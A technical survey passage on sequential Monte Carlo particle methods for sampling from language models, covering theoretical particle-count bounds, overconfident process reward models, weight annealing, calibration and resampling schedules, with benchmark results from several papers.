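A perfect twist now gives an exact sample with one particle. If the chi-square error is 0.0001 at each of 100 steps, 100 particles guarantee an error of 0.1, compared with about two million for ordinary SMC. The advantage is much smaller for a poor twist. With a chi-square error of 1 at every step, the method still needs about a million particles, and filling each place takes up to about $\eta$ attempts on average. The developer also must know a safe value for $\eta$ in advance. If the twist can suddenly raise a score a thousandfold, nearly all attempts at ordinary steps will fail.

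With a single particle, the method is the same as local tilting, so any additional particles only correct for errors in the twist. A variant that scores every possible next step and accepts or restarts whole runs needs a number of particles roughly proportional to the number of steps, $T$, times the square of the twist's largest relative error. If that error is 1%, the variant would start to need more particles at around 10,000 steps.

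### A limit for methods that never look ahead

Golowich and colleagues prove that no rule for copying and dropping prefixes can make a few particles enough for texts of every length, provided that the particles kept at each step depend only on the scores up to that step. The result covers every resampling scheme of this kind, and also methods that inspect the scores of all possible prefixes before choosing which to keep.

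Suppose the coverage is 2 and the twist is always within a factor of $e^3 \approx 20$ of the optimal twist. For sufficiently long texts, no such method can guarantee good samples with

$$N \le \frac{\log T}{4\log\log T}$$

particles. On some task, there will be a set of texts that has at least half of the target's probability, but that the method outputs with a probability below $T^{-1/5}$.

The proof builds on the earlier example of scores that arrive one step late, which defeats any such method with one particle. To defeat two particles, the proof divides the text into blocks. The score for a block's first bit arrives only at the end of the block, and the bits in between contain the task that defeats one particle. If both particles choose the same first bit, the choice is a guess. If they choose different bits, each branch has only one particle, which fails at the task inside. Repeating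 the construction defeats three particles, then four, but the text must be enormously longer each time.

This limit grows so slowly with length that it is very weak in practice. At $T = 10{,}000$ the formula gives 1.04 particles, and it reaches 2 only at about 200 billion steps. The theorem matters mainly because it shows that no fixed number of particles is enough for all lengths, even when the twist is never off by more than a constant factor. As of March 2026, Golowich and colleagues had left open where the true requirement lies between this slow growth and the roughly linear growth in their guarantees.

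### What one-step errors cost

Zhu and Lu state their results in terms of the twist's Bellman error $\varepsilon$, its largest relative one-step mismatch. They also assume that a score never rises or falls by more than a factor $L$ in one step. For an error of $\delta$ with the base model as the proposal, a sufficient number of particles is

$$N = \frac{L^6\,T\,(1+\varepsilon)^{6(T-1)}}{2\delta}.$$

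They also prove a lower bound on the running time of any algorithm that gets information about the task only by sampling next steps from the base model and querying the twist. In the worst case, the running time grows at least in proportion to $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$. The bound also covers backtracking and other searches, as long as the algorithm outputs only texts it has generated.

The table applies these results to $T = 100$, $L = 2$ and $\delta = 0.1$. It also includes their bound of $2T\varepsilon$ for local tilting and their formula for SMC with a twist-guided proposal, which doesn't depend on $L$.

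| Bellman error | Local tilting: error at most | Worst-case growth factor | Sufficient particles, base model proposes | Sufficient particles, twist-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 32,000 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 1.07 | 58,000 | 365 |
| 0.01 | 2 (uninformative) | 1.9 | 12 million | 800,000 |
| 0.1 | 20 (uninformative) | 575 | about $10^{29}$ | about $10^{29}$ |

The growth factor is a rate, not a particle count, and the proof multiplies it by 1/6. Its dependence on length matters most. With a Bellman error of 0.1, it rises from 575 at 100 steps to about $4\times10^{27}$ at 1,000 steps. With an error of 0.01, it rises from 1.9 to 760 over the same range.

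The exponential growth disappears if the Bellman error shrinks as texts get longer. If $\varepsilon$ is at most $1/T$, then $(1+\varepsilon)^{6(T-1)}$ never exceeds $e^6 \approx 400$, and SMC's total computation is of order $L^6T^2/\delta$. This is polynomial in the length but can still be large. Raising $L$ from 2 to 10 multiplies the sufficient number of particles by more than 15,000.

For a perfect twist, the table gives 32,000 particles, far below the two million from the other paper, mainly because it uses a stricter assumption. A coverage of 2 only prevents the optimal score from more than doubling in one step, whereas $L = 2$ also prevents it from falling by more than half. A 0/1 test violates this assumption whenever a prefix can no longer pass and its score drops to zero.

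The twist-guided proposal greatly reduces the number of particles needed when the Bellman error is small. But when a step is a whole sentence, the algorithm has to estimate the average score of the possible next steps from many sampled continuations, which can take more computation than the smaller population saves. Zhu and Lu also caution that fewer than about $T$ particles may do no better than local tilting. At $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, local tilting has a guaranteed error of at most 0.1 with one particle, while their formula for SMC with the same proposal requires 135. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect eight particles to do better than one when the twist is this good, though comparing two upper bounds doesn't prove that a small population is worse.

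### How small errors multiply

The two papers hold different things fixed as the text gets longer, so their results seem to disagree. Zhu and Lu find that the computation needed can grow exponentially with length unless the twist's one-step error is tiny. Golowich and colleagues find that it grows only polynomially, even for a twist that is always wrong by some constant factor.

Consider a version of the construction that Zhu and Lu use for their lower bound. The base model is equally likely to write any of 575 openings, each 67 steps long, and every prefix has a score of 1 until the opening is complete. Over the remaining 33 steps, the score of one secret opening rises by about 10% per step, while the scores of all the others fall by the same factor. The secret opening ends with a score of about 24, and each of the others with about 1/24. The other 574 scores also add up to about 24, so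 the secret opening has about half of the tilted target's probability.

Each score is consistent with the next to within 10%, but the errors multiply. By the time the secret opening is complete, 33 errors of 10% have compounded, and the twist gives it a score of 1 when its true value is about 24. Nothing distinguishes this opening from the others before then, so a sampler has to try a large fraction of the 575 openings. Eight particles have at most a 1.4% chance of including it.

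The chi-square error reflects this problem. At step 67, the secret opening should have half of the population but has only 1/575 of it under the twist, so $\chi^2$ is about 143. In the same construction, $\chi^2$ grows exponentially with the length of the text. The polynomial guarantees of Golowich and colleagues assume that the chi-square error stays bounded as $T$ grows, so they don't cover such cases.

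Zhu and Lu confirm this by replacing the one-step error with the largest relative error in a prefix's whole value, $\varepsilon_g$. The sufficient number becomes

$$N = \frac{L^6\,T\,(1+\varepsilon_g)^6}{2\delta},$$

with no $T$ in the exponent. If every score is within 10% of the true value, about 57,000 particles suffice in the setting of the table. Such a twist can still have a one-step error of up to 21%, since one score may be too high and the next too low. The one-step formula would then ask for more than $10^{53}$ particles. It allows for errors that all push in the same direction, whereas in the three-letter example they kept cancelling.

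Even the whole-value error can be too pessimistic, because it depends on the worst prefix. Golowich and colleagues describe a task in which every text has the same potential, but the twist overrates one rare opening. With 100 steps, the opening has a base probability of $2^{-50}$. Its score doubles at every step until it is $2^{50}$ times too high, then halves at every step until it is correct again. The chi-square error never exceeds about 1, and nearly every run is unaffected because it never contains the opening. The worst-case formulas would still give an enormous number of particles.

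As Zhu and Lu point out, some methods train a twist so that successive scores agree, which controls the one-step error. Others train it to predict the final potential from completed continuations, which is closer to controlling the whole-value error. Early scores may still have large errors even when successive scores nearly agree. Comparing a sample of early scores with the outcomes of many continuations would test for those errors directly, although it could miss rare openings like the secret one.

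### Experiments with a known target

On most tasks, nobody can measure the distance from the tilted target, because there is no independent way to sample from it. Golowich and colleagues avoid this problem with a task they call prompt switching. The base model is Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with one prompt, and the target is the same model with another prompt. The final potential is the ratio of a text's probabilities under the two prompts. The optimal twist is then the same ratio for a prefix, which is easy to compute, and running the model with the other prompt produces exact samples from the target.

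One experiment tested the effect of twist error by using the same short-story prompt for the base model and the target, so the correct score was 1 for every prefix. It then used a misleading twist that favored a different style, such as a news article, early in the text. This preference faded to nothing by the last token. The experiment covered 50 styles, with 200 SMC runs per style, 32 particles per run, and texts of 64 tokens. Sampling error was larger the further the twist moved the distribution halfway through the text from the correct one, with a correlation of 0.81. Three other sets of prompts and a milder distortion gave similar results.

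A separate test of coverage used a perfect twist and a target prompt that asked for one of 50 styles that the base prompt did not mention. The texts were 32 tokens long, and the test again used 32 particles. The sampling error was clearly correlated with the average KL divergence per token between the target and the base model. This average stood in for coverage because the largest ratio, which appears in the theorem, was too large to compute. With misleading twists, raising the number of particles from 2 to 128 reduced the error, and SMC did better than local tilting and best-of-$N$.

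These results support the theory's account of what makes sampling difficult, but not its estimates of how many particles are needed. The chi-square errors were far larger than the number of particles, so the bounds guaranteed nothing, but SMC still benefited from the twist. The experiments also replaced both the theorem's measures with KL divergences, which are easier to estimate. A correlation with these can't show that chi-square error is the right measure, since a more misleading style would probably score worse on any measure of distance.

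Golowich and colleagues measured sampling error by comparing the average log-probabilities, under both prompts, of the tokens in SMC's outputs with those in exact samples. This measure is weaker than total variation distance, because two different distributions can agree on these averages. They chose it partly because 32 particles were too few to bring the whole distribution close to the target, even in this simple setting.

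Each test used texts of a fixed length, only 32 or 64 tokens, so the tests can't show whether the necessary number of particles grows with $T$, with $\sqrt T$ or more slowly, or whether small errors multiply over the thousands of tokens in a long solution. The misleading twists were also designed to become accurate again as the text went on, so the results don't cover a trained reward model that stays wrong until the final answer.

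## What happens when the reward model is overconfident early in a text?

Trained process reward models often score partial solutions higher than their chances of success justify. Puri and colleagues present particle methods as protection against such errors. Giannone and colleagues found that particle methods are also vulnerable to these errors, and proposed two remedies.

### The case for random resampling

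Beam search always drops the lowest-scoring prefixes, even if the reward model scored one of them too low. Puri and colleagues call this early pruning. Their softmax resampling gives every prefix some chance of surviving.

Suppose seven of eight prefixes score 0.9 and the eighth, the only one that leads to a correct answer, scores 0.5. A beam search that keeps the best four always drops the eighth. With softmax weights on these scores, it has 8.7% of the weight and survives multinomial resampling with probability 52%, compared with 66% if all the weights were equal. Resampling once therefore does little more harm than chance alone. But if the reward model repeats these scores at every step, the expected number of copies of the eighth prefix falls by about 30% each time.

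The main results are in an earlier version of the paper, *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025). The tests used MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME 2024, a harder competition with 30 problems. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model scored the steps, and each method could generate 64 solutions per problem. DVTS, a variant of beam search, runs several independent searches in parallel.

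| Model | One greedy answer | Best of 64 | DVTS | Particle method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 / 0.0 | 46.6 / 3.3 | 52.8 / 6.6 | 59.6 / 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 / 6.6 | 58.6 / 10.0 | 65.7 / 13.3 | 74.4 / 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 / 10.0 | 82.6 / 13.3 | 83.4 / 16.6 | 85.4 / 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 / 16.6 | 83.0 / 20.0 | 85.4 / 20.0 | 87.0 / 23.3 |

Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, then on AIME 2024. The particle method came first in every row, but its lead over DVTS on AIME was only one or two problems. On MATH500 the lead was large for the two Llama models and at most two percentage points for the two mathematics models.

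The claim of 4 to 16 times better scaling comes from the same comparison. With the smaller Llama model, DVTS needed 32 generations to match the particle method's results with 8, and with the larger model it needed 128. Puri and colleagues left out ordinary beam search, partly because earlier work had found DVTS better at budgets above 16. DVTS already preserves some diversity by keeping its searches separate, and it differs from the particle method in other ways. So the results support the particle method as a whole, but they don't isolate the benefit of choosing survivors at random.

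Another of their experiments suggests that a single large population still loses useful prefixes. On 100 MATH500 problems with the smaller Llama model, independent groups of 16 particles scaled better overall than one group with the same total budget. A high-scoring prefix can take over its own group, but it can't displace particles in the others.

### Evidence of overconfidence

In the overconfidence check mentioned earlier, Giannone and colleagues scored 1,000-token partial solutions to 128 MATH500 problems. The reward model's scores were consistently higher than the success rates estimated by sampling, and a weaker reward model did worse.

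Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, measured the same problem for six language models. They generated several continuations of each prefix and counted how many ended in a correct answer. The average gap between the reward model's score and the actual success rate, measured over groups of prefixes with similar scores, ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500 and from 0.24 to 0.51 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. One reason is that the score doesn't account for which language model will finish the solution. A weak model may fail after a first step from which a strong model would reach the correct answer.

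Commitment comes too early when the differences between scores are larger than the evidence supports. High scores alone don't cause this. Adding 0.3 to every score leaves a softmax of the scores unchanged. If the weights are proportional to the scores, raising scores of 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.7 even reduces the better prefix's advantage, from a factor of 2 to 1.4. A histogram showing that scores are too high therefore can't establish that the differences between them are too large.

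The particle weights are more direct evidence. In AIME runs with Qwen3-1.7B, Giannone and colleagues found that the variance of the weights rose quickly over the first 50 steps, as a few particles came to dominate. Their pseudocode takes the logarithm of each score before the softmax, which makes the weights proportional to the scores, so the weights can differ by much more than under a softmax of the raw scores.

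They also found that runs on AIME 2025 with a higher ESS had a higher pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct. This correlation doesn't show that a low ESS causes failure. Suppose the reward model gives every prefix of an easy problem a score near 0.9, but its scores on a hard problem vary widely. Easy problems will then have both a higher ESS and a higher success rate than hard ones, even if resampling has no effect on accuracy. Pooling runs with different numbers of particles could also produce the correlation, since ESS and pass@1 can both change with $N$. And sometimes a low ESS is appropriate, because one prefix really is much better than the others.

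A better test is to change the weights on the same problems and see whether accuracy changes. The first remedy does this, although the pseudocode also replaces multinomial resampling with a less random scheme.

### Flattening the weights

The first remedy, entropic annealing, makes the weights more even when the ESS is low. If $s_i$ is the score of particle $i$, the method computes a temperature $\tau_t$ and new weights:

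$$\tau_t = \frac{N}{\mathrm{ESS}}\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right), \qquad W_i \propto s_i^{1/\tau_t}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and a higher temperature brings them closer together. The formula uses the ESS from before flattening.

In an example with eight particles and a text of 100 steps, one particle has a score of 0.9 and the others have 0.1 each, so the ESS is 2.9 and $N/\mathrm{ESS}$ is 2.75. The table shows the effect of the formula at different steps.

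| | Temperature | Odds over each rival | Expected copies of the top prefix | ESS after flattening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annealing | 1 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Step 10 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| Step 40 | 1.65 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Step 90, formula alone | 0.28 | about 3,000 | 8.0 | 1.0 |

As the last row shows, the factor $1-t/T$ in the printed formula takes the temperature to 0 at the end, where the best particle replaces all the others. Giannone and colleagues write that the temperature instead approaches 1, which would restore the ordinary weights. Their experiments avoid a temperature of 0 because they anneal only in the first half of the steps, and only when the ESS is at most $N/2$. The factor $1-t/T$ is then at least 1/2 and the other factor at least 2, so the temperature never falls below 1. The pseudocode also sets 1 as a minimum.

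As a side effect of the threshold, a prefix with a larger lead over its rivals can get fewer copies. At step 10, a prefix with 5.8 times the score of each of its seven rivals leaves the ESS just above $N/2$, so it keeps its full weight and gets 3.6 copies on average. A prefix with nine times the score of each rival triggers the annealing and gets only 2.1 copies on average.

The annealing temperature depends on how uneven the reward model's scores are, and the method doesn't measure how wrong they are. If the scores were the true values raised to a power $c$, as in the earlier model of an overconfident twist, a temperature of exactly $c$ would correct them. If the scores of 0.9 and 0.1 were instead accurate success probabilities, the top prefix should get its 4.5 copies, and annealing would waste computation on the others. Annealing also can't correct a wrong ranking, as Giannone and colleagues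 acknowledge.

The method never divides out the flattened scores, so annealing also changes the target distribution. Dividing them out at the next step, as ratio weights do, would avoid this.

### Looking one step ahead

The second remedy, look-ahead modulation, collects more evidence before resampling. The language model writes a trial next step for each particle, and the reward model scores it. The algorithm multiplies the particle's weight by this score, resamples, and discards the trial step. The language model then writes a new next step for each surviving particle.

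Suppose a wrong solution starts with a score of 0.95 and a correct one with 0.52. Without look-ahead, the odds favor the wrong solution by 1.8 to 1. If their trial steps score 0.3 and 0.7 respectively, the odds become 1.3 to 1 in favor of the correct solution. However, a single trial step gives a noisy estimate. If a prefix's continuations score 0.9 half of the time and 0.1 otherwise, one trial step will make the prefix look either excellent or hopeless.

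Look-ahead modulation adapts the auxiliary particle filter, a statistical technique that also resamples on a forecast. The auxiliary filter later divides the forecast out of the weights, but the published version of look-ahead modulation does not. Its target therefore includes an extra factor for the expected score of the next step, in addition to the actual score of that step.

For the two Qwen3 models tested, adding look-ahead to entropic annealing raised accuracy on AIME by 0.6 to 2.2 points, averaged over budgets of 2 to 32 particles. The benefit was much larger with Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME 2024, where eight particles with look-ahead did about as well as 32 with annealing alone. Look-ahead added modest computation because it ran in only 10% to 12% of steps.

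### Where the gains appear

The most striking result for entropic annealing comes from Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025, with the model's long reasoning mode switched off. Giannone and colleagues compared two limits on solution length.

| Method | 4,000 tokens | 12,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 6.7% | 16.6% |
| Best-of-$N$ | 13.3% | 28.8% |
| Plain particle method | 20.0% | 26.6% |
| With entropic annealing | 18.9% | 38.9% |

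At 12,000 tokens, annealing added about four correct answers out of 30, a relative gain of 46%. This is close to the maximum of 50% that Giannone and colleagues report in their abstract. The plain particle method did slightly worse than best-of-$N$ at this length, as one would expect if early commitment were harmful. At 4,000 tokens, annealing brought no gain.

One explanation may be that annealing tends to produce longer solutions, which a low limit would cut off. In an example that Giannone and colleagues print in full, the plain method stopped after 3,206 tokens without an answer, while the annealed one reached the correct answer after 5,472. However, the annealed solution's reasoning is wrong, because it places a point with a negative $x$-coordinate in the fourth quadrant, where $x$ is positive. It still counts as a full success when accuracy is measured on final answers.

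Longer solutions also take more time. In tests with Qwen2.5-1.5B, runs with annealing took 29% to 37% longer than plain runs with the same number of particles. A comparison at equal time would therefore give the plain method more particles.

The gains were smaller or absent on easier benchmarks. On a subset of MATH500, annealing raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 60% to 66%, but it raised the 7B model's accuracy only from 70% to 71%. It made almost no difference on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems.

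Giannone and colleagues also state that annealing helps most with few particles and less as more are added, but their own AIME results suggest the opposite. They summarise accuracy over budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 particles in two ways, one giving more weight to large budgets and the other to small ones. The gain from annealing was larger when large budgets had more weight, for all eight combinations of model and year. When small budgets had more weight, annealing did worse than the plain method in four of the eight.

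Averaging their results for each budget over the eight combinations gives a clearer picture:

| Particles | Plain particle method | With entropic annealing | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.3% | 11.3% | −1.0 |
| 4 | 13.8% | 13.9% | +0.1 |
| 8 | 13.4% | 17.0% | +3.6 |
| 16 | 17.3% | 21.0% | +3.8 |
| 32 | 19.1% | 24.5% | +5.4 |

Annealing brought no gain at two particles because of its threshold. The ESS of two particles can't be less than 1, which is $N/2$, so annealing could start only if one particle had all the weight. Yet in the weighting that favors small budgets, two-particle runs count for more than half of the total. At that budget, the difference between the methods ranged from −5 to +4 points across the eight combinations, even though annealing could hardly have started. Differences of this size at a single budget are therefore probably noise or an effect of the resampling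 scheme.

These results make it plausible that early commitment harms the plain method on long, hard problems. Its accuracy barely improved when the number of particles rose from 2 to 8. The results don't show what happens beyond 32 particles, where the advantage of annealing might still shrink.

### Calibrating the scores

Annealing responds to uneven weights whether or not they are justified, while calibration corrects the scores. If a reward model is calibrated, then, for example, 70% of the prefixes it scores at 0.7 lead to a correct answer. When correctness is scored as 0 or 1, the optimal twist for each prefix is the exact probability that it leads to a correct answer.

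Calibration should make early weights more even only where the evidence is weak. If a language model solves a problem 40% of the time and the first line gives little sign of whether an attempt will succeed, calibrated scores for two attempts might be 0.38 and 0.42, and the weights would differ by only about 10%. Once one attempt makes a serious mistake, the scores can move further apart.

Park and colleagues calibrated a reward model with 500 problems from the MATH training set. For each prefix, they sampled continuations from the language model and recorded the fraction that succeeded. They then replaced the reward model's last layer with one that predicts quantiles of the success probability, such as a cautious estimate that the true value should exceed 90% of the time. The average calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.10 on AIME solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Simpler methods, which apply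 the same correction to every score, generally failed on AIME because they can't adjust for the problem or the position in the solution.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful weights. With the smallest Llama model, the error on AIME fell from 0.24 to 0.004, but that model solves only 0.4% of the problems. A score near zero for every prefix would have almost the same error and wouldn't help choose which prefix to keep. Park and colleagues give a similar warning about this type of measure.

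They point out that ranking solutions in best-of-$N$ or beam search doesn't require calibration, because only the order of the scores matters. SMC also uses the size of the differences, so calibration could matter more there. However, they tested calibration for a different use, deciding how many solutions to generate for each problem. The uncalibrated model overestimated the chance of success so much that it allowed only about one solution out of a possible 64. For the smallest Llama model on MATH500, this gave an accuracy of 23%, compared with 46% for the calibrated version, which used 64% of the full budget, and 48% for the full 64 solutions.

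The cautious estimates that help with budgets would make poor weights. Suppose one prefix is known to have a success probability of 0.5, and another is equally likely to have 0.1 or 0.9. Both succeed half the time on average, so the optimal twist assigns them the same value. An estimate at the 10% quantile would give the first five times the weight of the second.

In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) use conditional optimal transport to learn the whole distribution of the success probability from the reward model's internal state. The quantiles of this distribution always stay in order, whereas separately predicted quantiles can cross. Averaging over the distribution gives the expected success probability, which a twist needs. Their method substantially improved calibration when the reward model already ranked solutions reliably. They too tested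 its effect on the number of solutions to generate, and generally found better accuracy than with uncalibrated scores.

A calibrated reward model can still be overconfident on harder problems. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge of finished answers whose probabilities were slightly too low across its full training set. On hard problems, it gave an average probability of 0.28 when 17% of the answers were correct. It still ranked answers well, with an 89% chance of scoring a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The calibration correction had two parameters, fitted on answers of mixed difficulty, and did not carry over to a set in which most answers were wrong. Prefix scores calibrated on easy problems are likely to carry a similar risk.

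### Weights without a reward model

Another option is to take the weights from the language model's own uncertainty. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, use the entropy of the next-token distribution,

$$H = -\sum_{x'} p_0(x'\mid x_{1:t})\log p_0(x'\mid x_{1:t}),$$

which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as its probability spreads over more tokens. Their method multiplies a particle's weight by $e^{-H}$ at each step, and so favors prefixes that the model continues with confidence.

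These weights can collapse too. If a developer added up the entropy over a step of 128 tokens, a difference of just 0.05 per token would change the weight by a factor of about 600. The method therefore subtracts the average entropy of the particles, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a softmax to the negative of the result. (The printed formula omits the minus sign, which would favor the least certain prefixes.)

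This normalisation only loosely limits how much weight one particle can receive. With 16 particles, one can still receive about 80% of the weight if the other 15 have equal entropy. The normalisation also discards the size of the differences in entropy. If half of the particles have one entropy and half another, each particle in the favoured half always gets 7.4 times the weight of each particle in the other half, whether the gap is 0.01 or 1. Small, meaningless differences early in a text can therefore affect the weights as much as large ones.

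Giannone and colleagues tested the method on the hardest quarter of the AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 16 particles. Average accuracy on the 2024 problems was 22.8%, compared with 17.0% for 16 independent solutions. It was 8.3% compared with 4.9% on the 2025 problems, and 14.7% compared with 5.6% on the 2026 problems. Each year's quarter contains only seven or eight problems, and results varied widely between the ten runs. On the 2026 problems, for example, accuracy with resampling ranged from 4.9% to 26.3%.

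A model that is sure of a false assumption will have low entropy, so low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On a set of difficult medical questions, choosing the finished answer with the lowest entropy did slightly worse than choosing one at random, although resampling on entropy during generation improved the average score by 8.7%. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are heuristic and may make the method unstable.

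If every particle starts from the same false assumption, no choice of weights will help. One method for such problems gives a copy of the model a hint written by a stronger model, then mixes that copy's next-token predictions into the early steps. With eight particles, this raised accuracy on AIME 2026 to 62.5%, compared with 50.1% for independent solutions without a hint. The method changes what the particles contain before resampling begins, but it depends on having a useful hint.

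## When and how should particles be resampled?

Annealing, calibration and entropy scores all change the weights. A developer can also leave the weights alone and change how often the algorithm resamples or how it turns weights into numbers of copies. With ratio weights, the resampling schedule doesn't affect the distribution that the algorithm approaches as $N$ grows, but it can matter a lot for a small population.

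### Waiting until the weights are uneven

An algorithm can resample after every token, after every line or reasoning step, or only when the ESS falls below a threshold, usually $N/2$. Resampling too rarely wastes computation on prefixes with almost no weight, while doing it too often drops prefixes on weak evidence.

In the earlier example with prefixes A and B, the eight particles had an ESS of 4.9, so an $N/2$ threshold would have delayed resampling until the accurate score arrived. With four particles of each type, this threshold prevents early resampling however extreme the misleading scores are, because the four A particles share their weight equally and keep the ESS at 4 or more even if B's score is close to zero. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the rule triggers resampling only if the base model generates one or two A prefixes, which happens in 14% of runs. The B particles then hold at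 least a quarter of the weight, so multinomial resampling loses them all at most 10% of the time.

The rule gives less protection when only one prefix gets an undeserved high score. If one of eight particles scores 0.9 and the others score 0.1 each, the ESS is 2.9, and the algorithm resamples whether or not the high score is right.

When the evidence is reliable, it is better to replace failed particles immediately. In the earlier task with blocks of four bits, each particle fails a check with probability 1/2, after which its weight stays at zero. Eight particles complete eight blocks in 97% of runs if the algorithm resamples after every check, about 85% with an $N/2$ threshold, and only 3% if it never resamples. The threshold does worse than resampling after every check because some blocks start with only four working particles, which all fail together one time in 16, compared with one in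 256 for eight.

Many systems check the weights only at the end of a block of tokens. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this because the model's confidence over a whole block is more informative about a particle than its confidence at one step. The paper reports a final ESS of 2.65 to 3.52 for four particles and interprets this as a sign that the population didn't collapse, but as shown earlier, the ESS can't establish that. When Ahmadi and colleagues ran the same method with 16 particles on GSM8K, an average of 5.2 lineages survived with one model and 1.1 with another.

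*Sequential Monte Carlo as Approximate Sampling* (2015) argues that accurate averages are not enough for someone who wants samples, and instead bases its resampling rule on the $\infty$-ESS, which is 1 divided by the largest normalised weight. Two populations of 16 from the earlier table both have an ordinary ESS of 8, but the $\infty$-ESS is 3.3 for the one with a single particle at 0.305 and 8 for the one with eight particles at 1/8. The $\infty$-ESS therefore reacts more strongly to a single dominant particle, but like the ordinary ESS, it contains no information about ancestry.

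Copying particles takes little computation, so it's not a reason to resample rarely. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Emara, Barba da Costa et al., 2026) uses SMC to speed up a large model. A small model drafts several tokens for each particle, the large model reweights the drafts, and the algorithm resamples if the ESS is low. Copies share the stored computation for their common prefix, so the system can copy a particle by updating pointers. With eight particles, this sharing reduced the memory used for stored computation by 72%. The paper leaves open how much the loss of lineages adds to the error over many rounds.

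The number of particles can also vary during a run. *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (2026) uses more particles at block boundaries where the weight is spread out and fewer where it is concentrated. This saves computation, but if the weight is concentrated because of a scoring error, a smaller population is even more likely to lose the prefixes that were scored too low.

### How often to resample in power sampling

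The most direct test of the threshold comes from power sampling, which samples from the distribution proportional to $p_0(x)^\alpha$ for some $\alpha > 1$, so the final potential is $\phi = p_0^{\alpha-1}$. It uses no reward model and relies on the base model giving higher probability to correct answers.

Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, use the intermediate target $p_0(x_{1:t})^\alpha$. The twist is then $p_0(x_{1:t})^{\alpha-1}$, which leaves out how confidently the model will continue. The twist-guided proposal is then the same as sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$. The incremental weight is

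$$w_t = \sum_{x'} p_0(x'\mid x_{1:t-1})^\alpha.$$

The weight is close to 1 when the model is sure of the next token and small when many tokens are plausible. In the earlier example with openings "a" and "b" and $\alpha = 2$, temperature sampling picks "a" 69% of the time. The weight at the second token is $10\times0.1^2 = 0.1$ after "a" and 1 after "b", which corrects the share of "b" to 82%.

These weights can become extremely uneven over a long solution. The logarithm of $w_t$ is $-(\alpha-1)$ times the Rényi entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. At $\alpha = 4$, if this entropy differs between two particles by an average of 0.01 per token, their weights differ by a factor of about $10^{13}$ after 1,000 tokens.

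Azizi and colleagues varied the ESS threshold on MATH500, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B with $\alpha = 4$ and 64 particles. They checked the ESS every 64 tokens.

| Resample when the ESS is below | Accuracy | Average number of resampling events |
|---|---|---|
| Never resample | 72.6% | 0 |
| $N/4$ | 74.6% | 3.5 |
| $N/2$ | 76.2% | 7.0 |
| $3N/4$ | 75.6% | 12.0 |
| Always resample | 75.2% | 19.5 |

They conclude that resampling too rarely does more harm than resampling too often. The best threshold beats never resampling by 18 of the 500 problems, but beats constant resampling by only five. They attribute the five-problem gap to lineage loss, although they don't report how many lineages survive to the end of a run.

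Their advice to resample more often when in doubt may not hold for small populations or frequent checks. Even their most frequent schedule resampled only about 20 times. By the earlier rule of thumb, 64 particles take about 126 resampling events to reach a common ancestor by chance, while eight particles take about 14.

In separate results for the same model, most of the accuracy gain came from local tilting, although resampling still made a noticeable difference. A single answer at the model's normal temperature was correct 49.6% of the time. Lowering the temperature, which is local tilting for this target, raised accuracy to 69.0%. Weighting 64 particles without resampling gave 72.6%, and adding resampling gave 76.2%.

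### Introducing the tilt gradually

A schedule can also change how strongly early scores count. Let $\lambda_t$ rise from 0 to 1 during generation, and use $\psi_t^{\lambda_t}$ as the twist. The incremental weight is then

$$w_t = \frac{\psi_t^{\lambda_t}}{\psi_{t-1}^{\lambda_{t-1}}}$$

when the base model proposes. The intermediate scores still cancel, and the true potential applies in full at the end. Unlike entropic annealing as published, a ramp of this kind leaves the target unchanged.

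In the A/B example, setting $\lambda = 1/2$ at the first step changes the scores from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.95 and 0.32. The B particles' share of the weight rises from 10% to 25%, and the probability that multinomial resampling loses all of them falls from 43% to 10%.

Azizi and colleagues apply the same idea to power sampling by raising the exponent from 1 to 4 over the first tokens of a solution. Each increase multiplies a particle's weight by its prefix's probability raised to the size of the increase.

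| Length of ramp, in tokens | ESS after 64 tokens, out of 64 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 74.0% |
| 50 | 19.0 | 75.0% |
| 100 | 27.5 | 76.2% |
| 200 | 35.5 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 48.0 | 75.4% |

The early ESS kept rising with longer ramps, but accuracy peaked with a ramp of 100 tokens. A longer ramp delays good evidence, so particles can spend more time on poor solutions. Ramps of 50 to 400 tokens differed by at most six problems in accuracy, so the exact length probably matters little.

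### Texts that finish early

Some particles finish long before others. In the method of Azizi and colleagues, a finished particle stays in the population with an incremental weight of 1 at every later step, and resampling can still copy or drop it.

This is correct for the final target, but comparing finished and unfinished texts midway can be misleading. Each further token of an unfinished text multiplies its weight by at most 1. At $\alpha = 4$ and an average Rényi entropy of 0.05 per token, 100 more tokens reduce the weight by a factor of about three million. If a finished text has the same weight as one with 100 tokens still to go, resampling gives them the same expected number of copies, although the finished text should end up with nearly all the weight. A twist that predicted the remaining tokens would correct for this.

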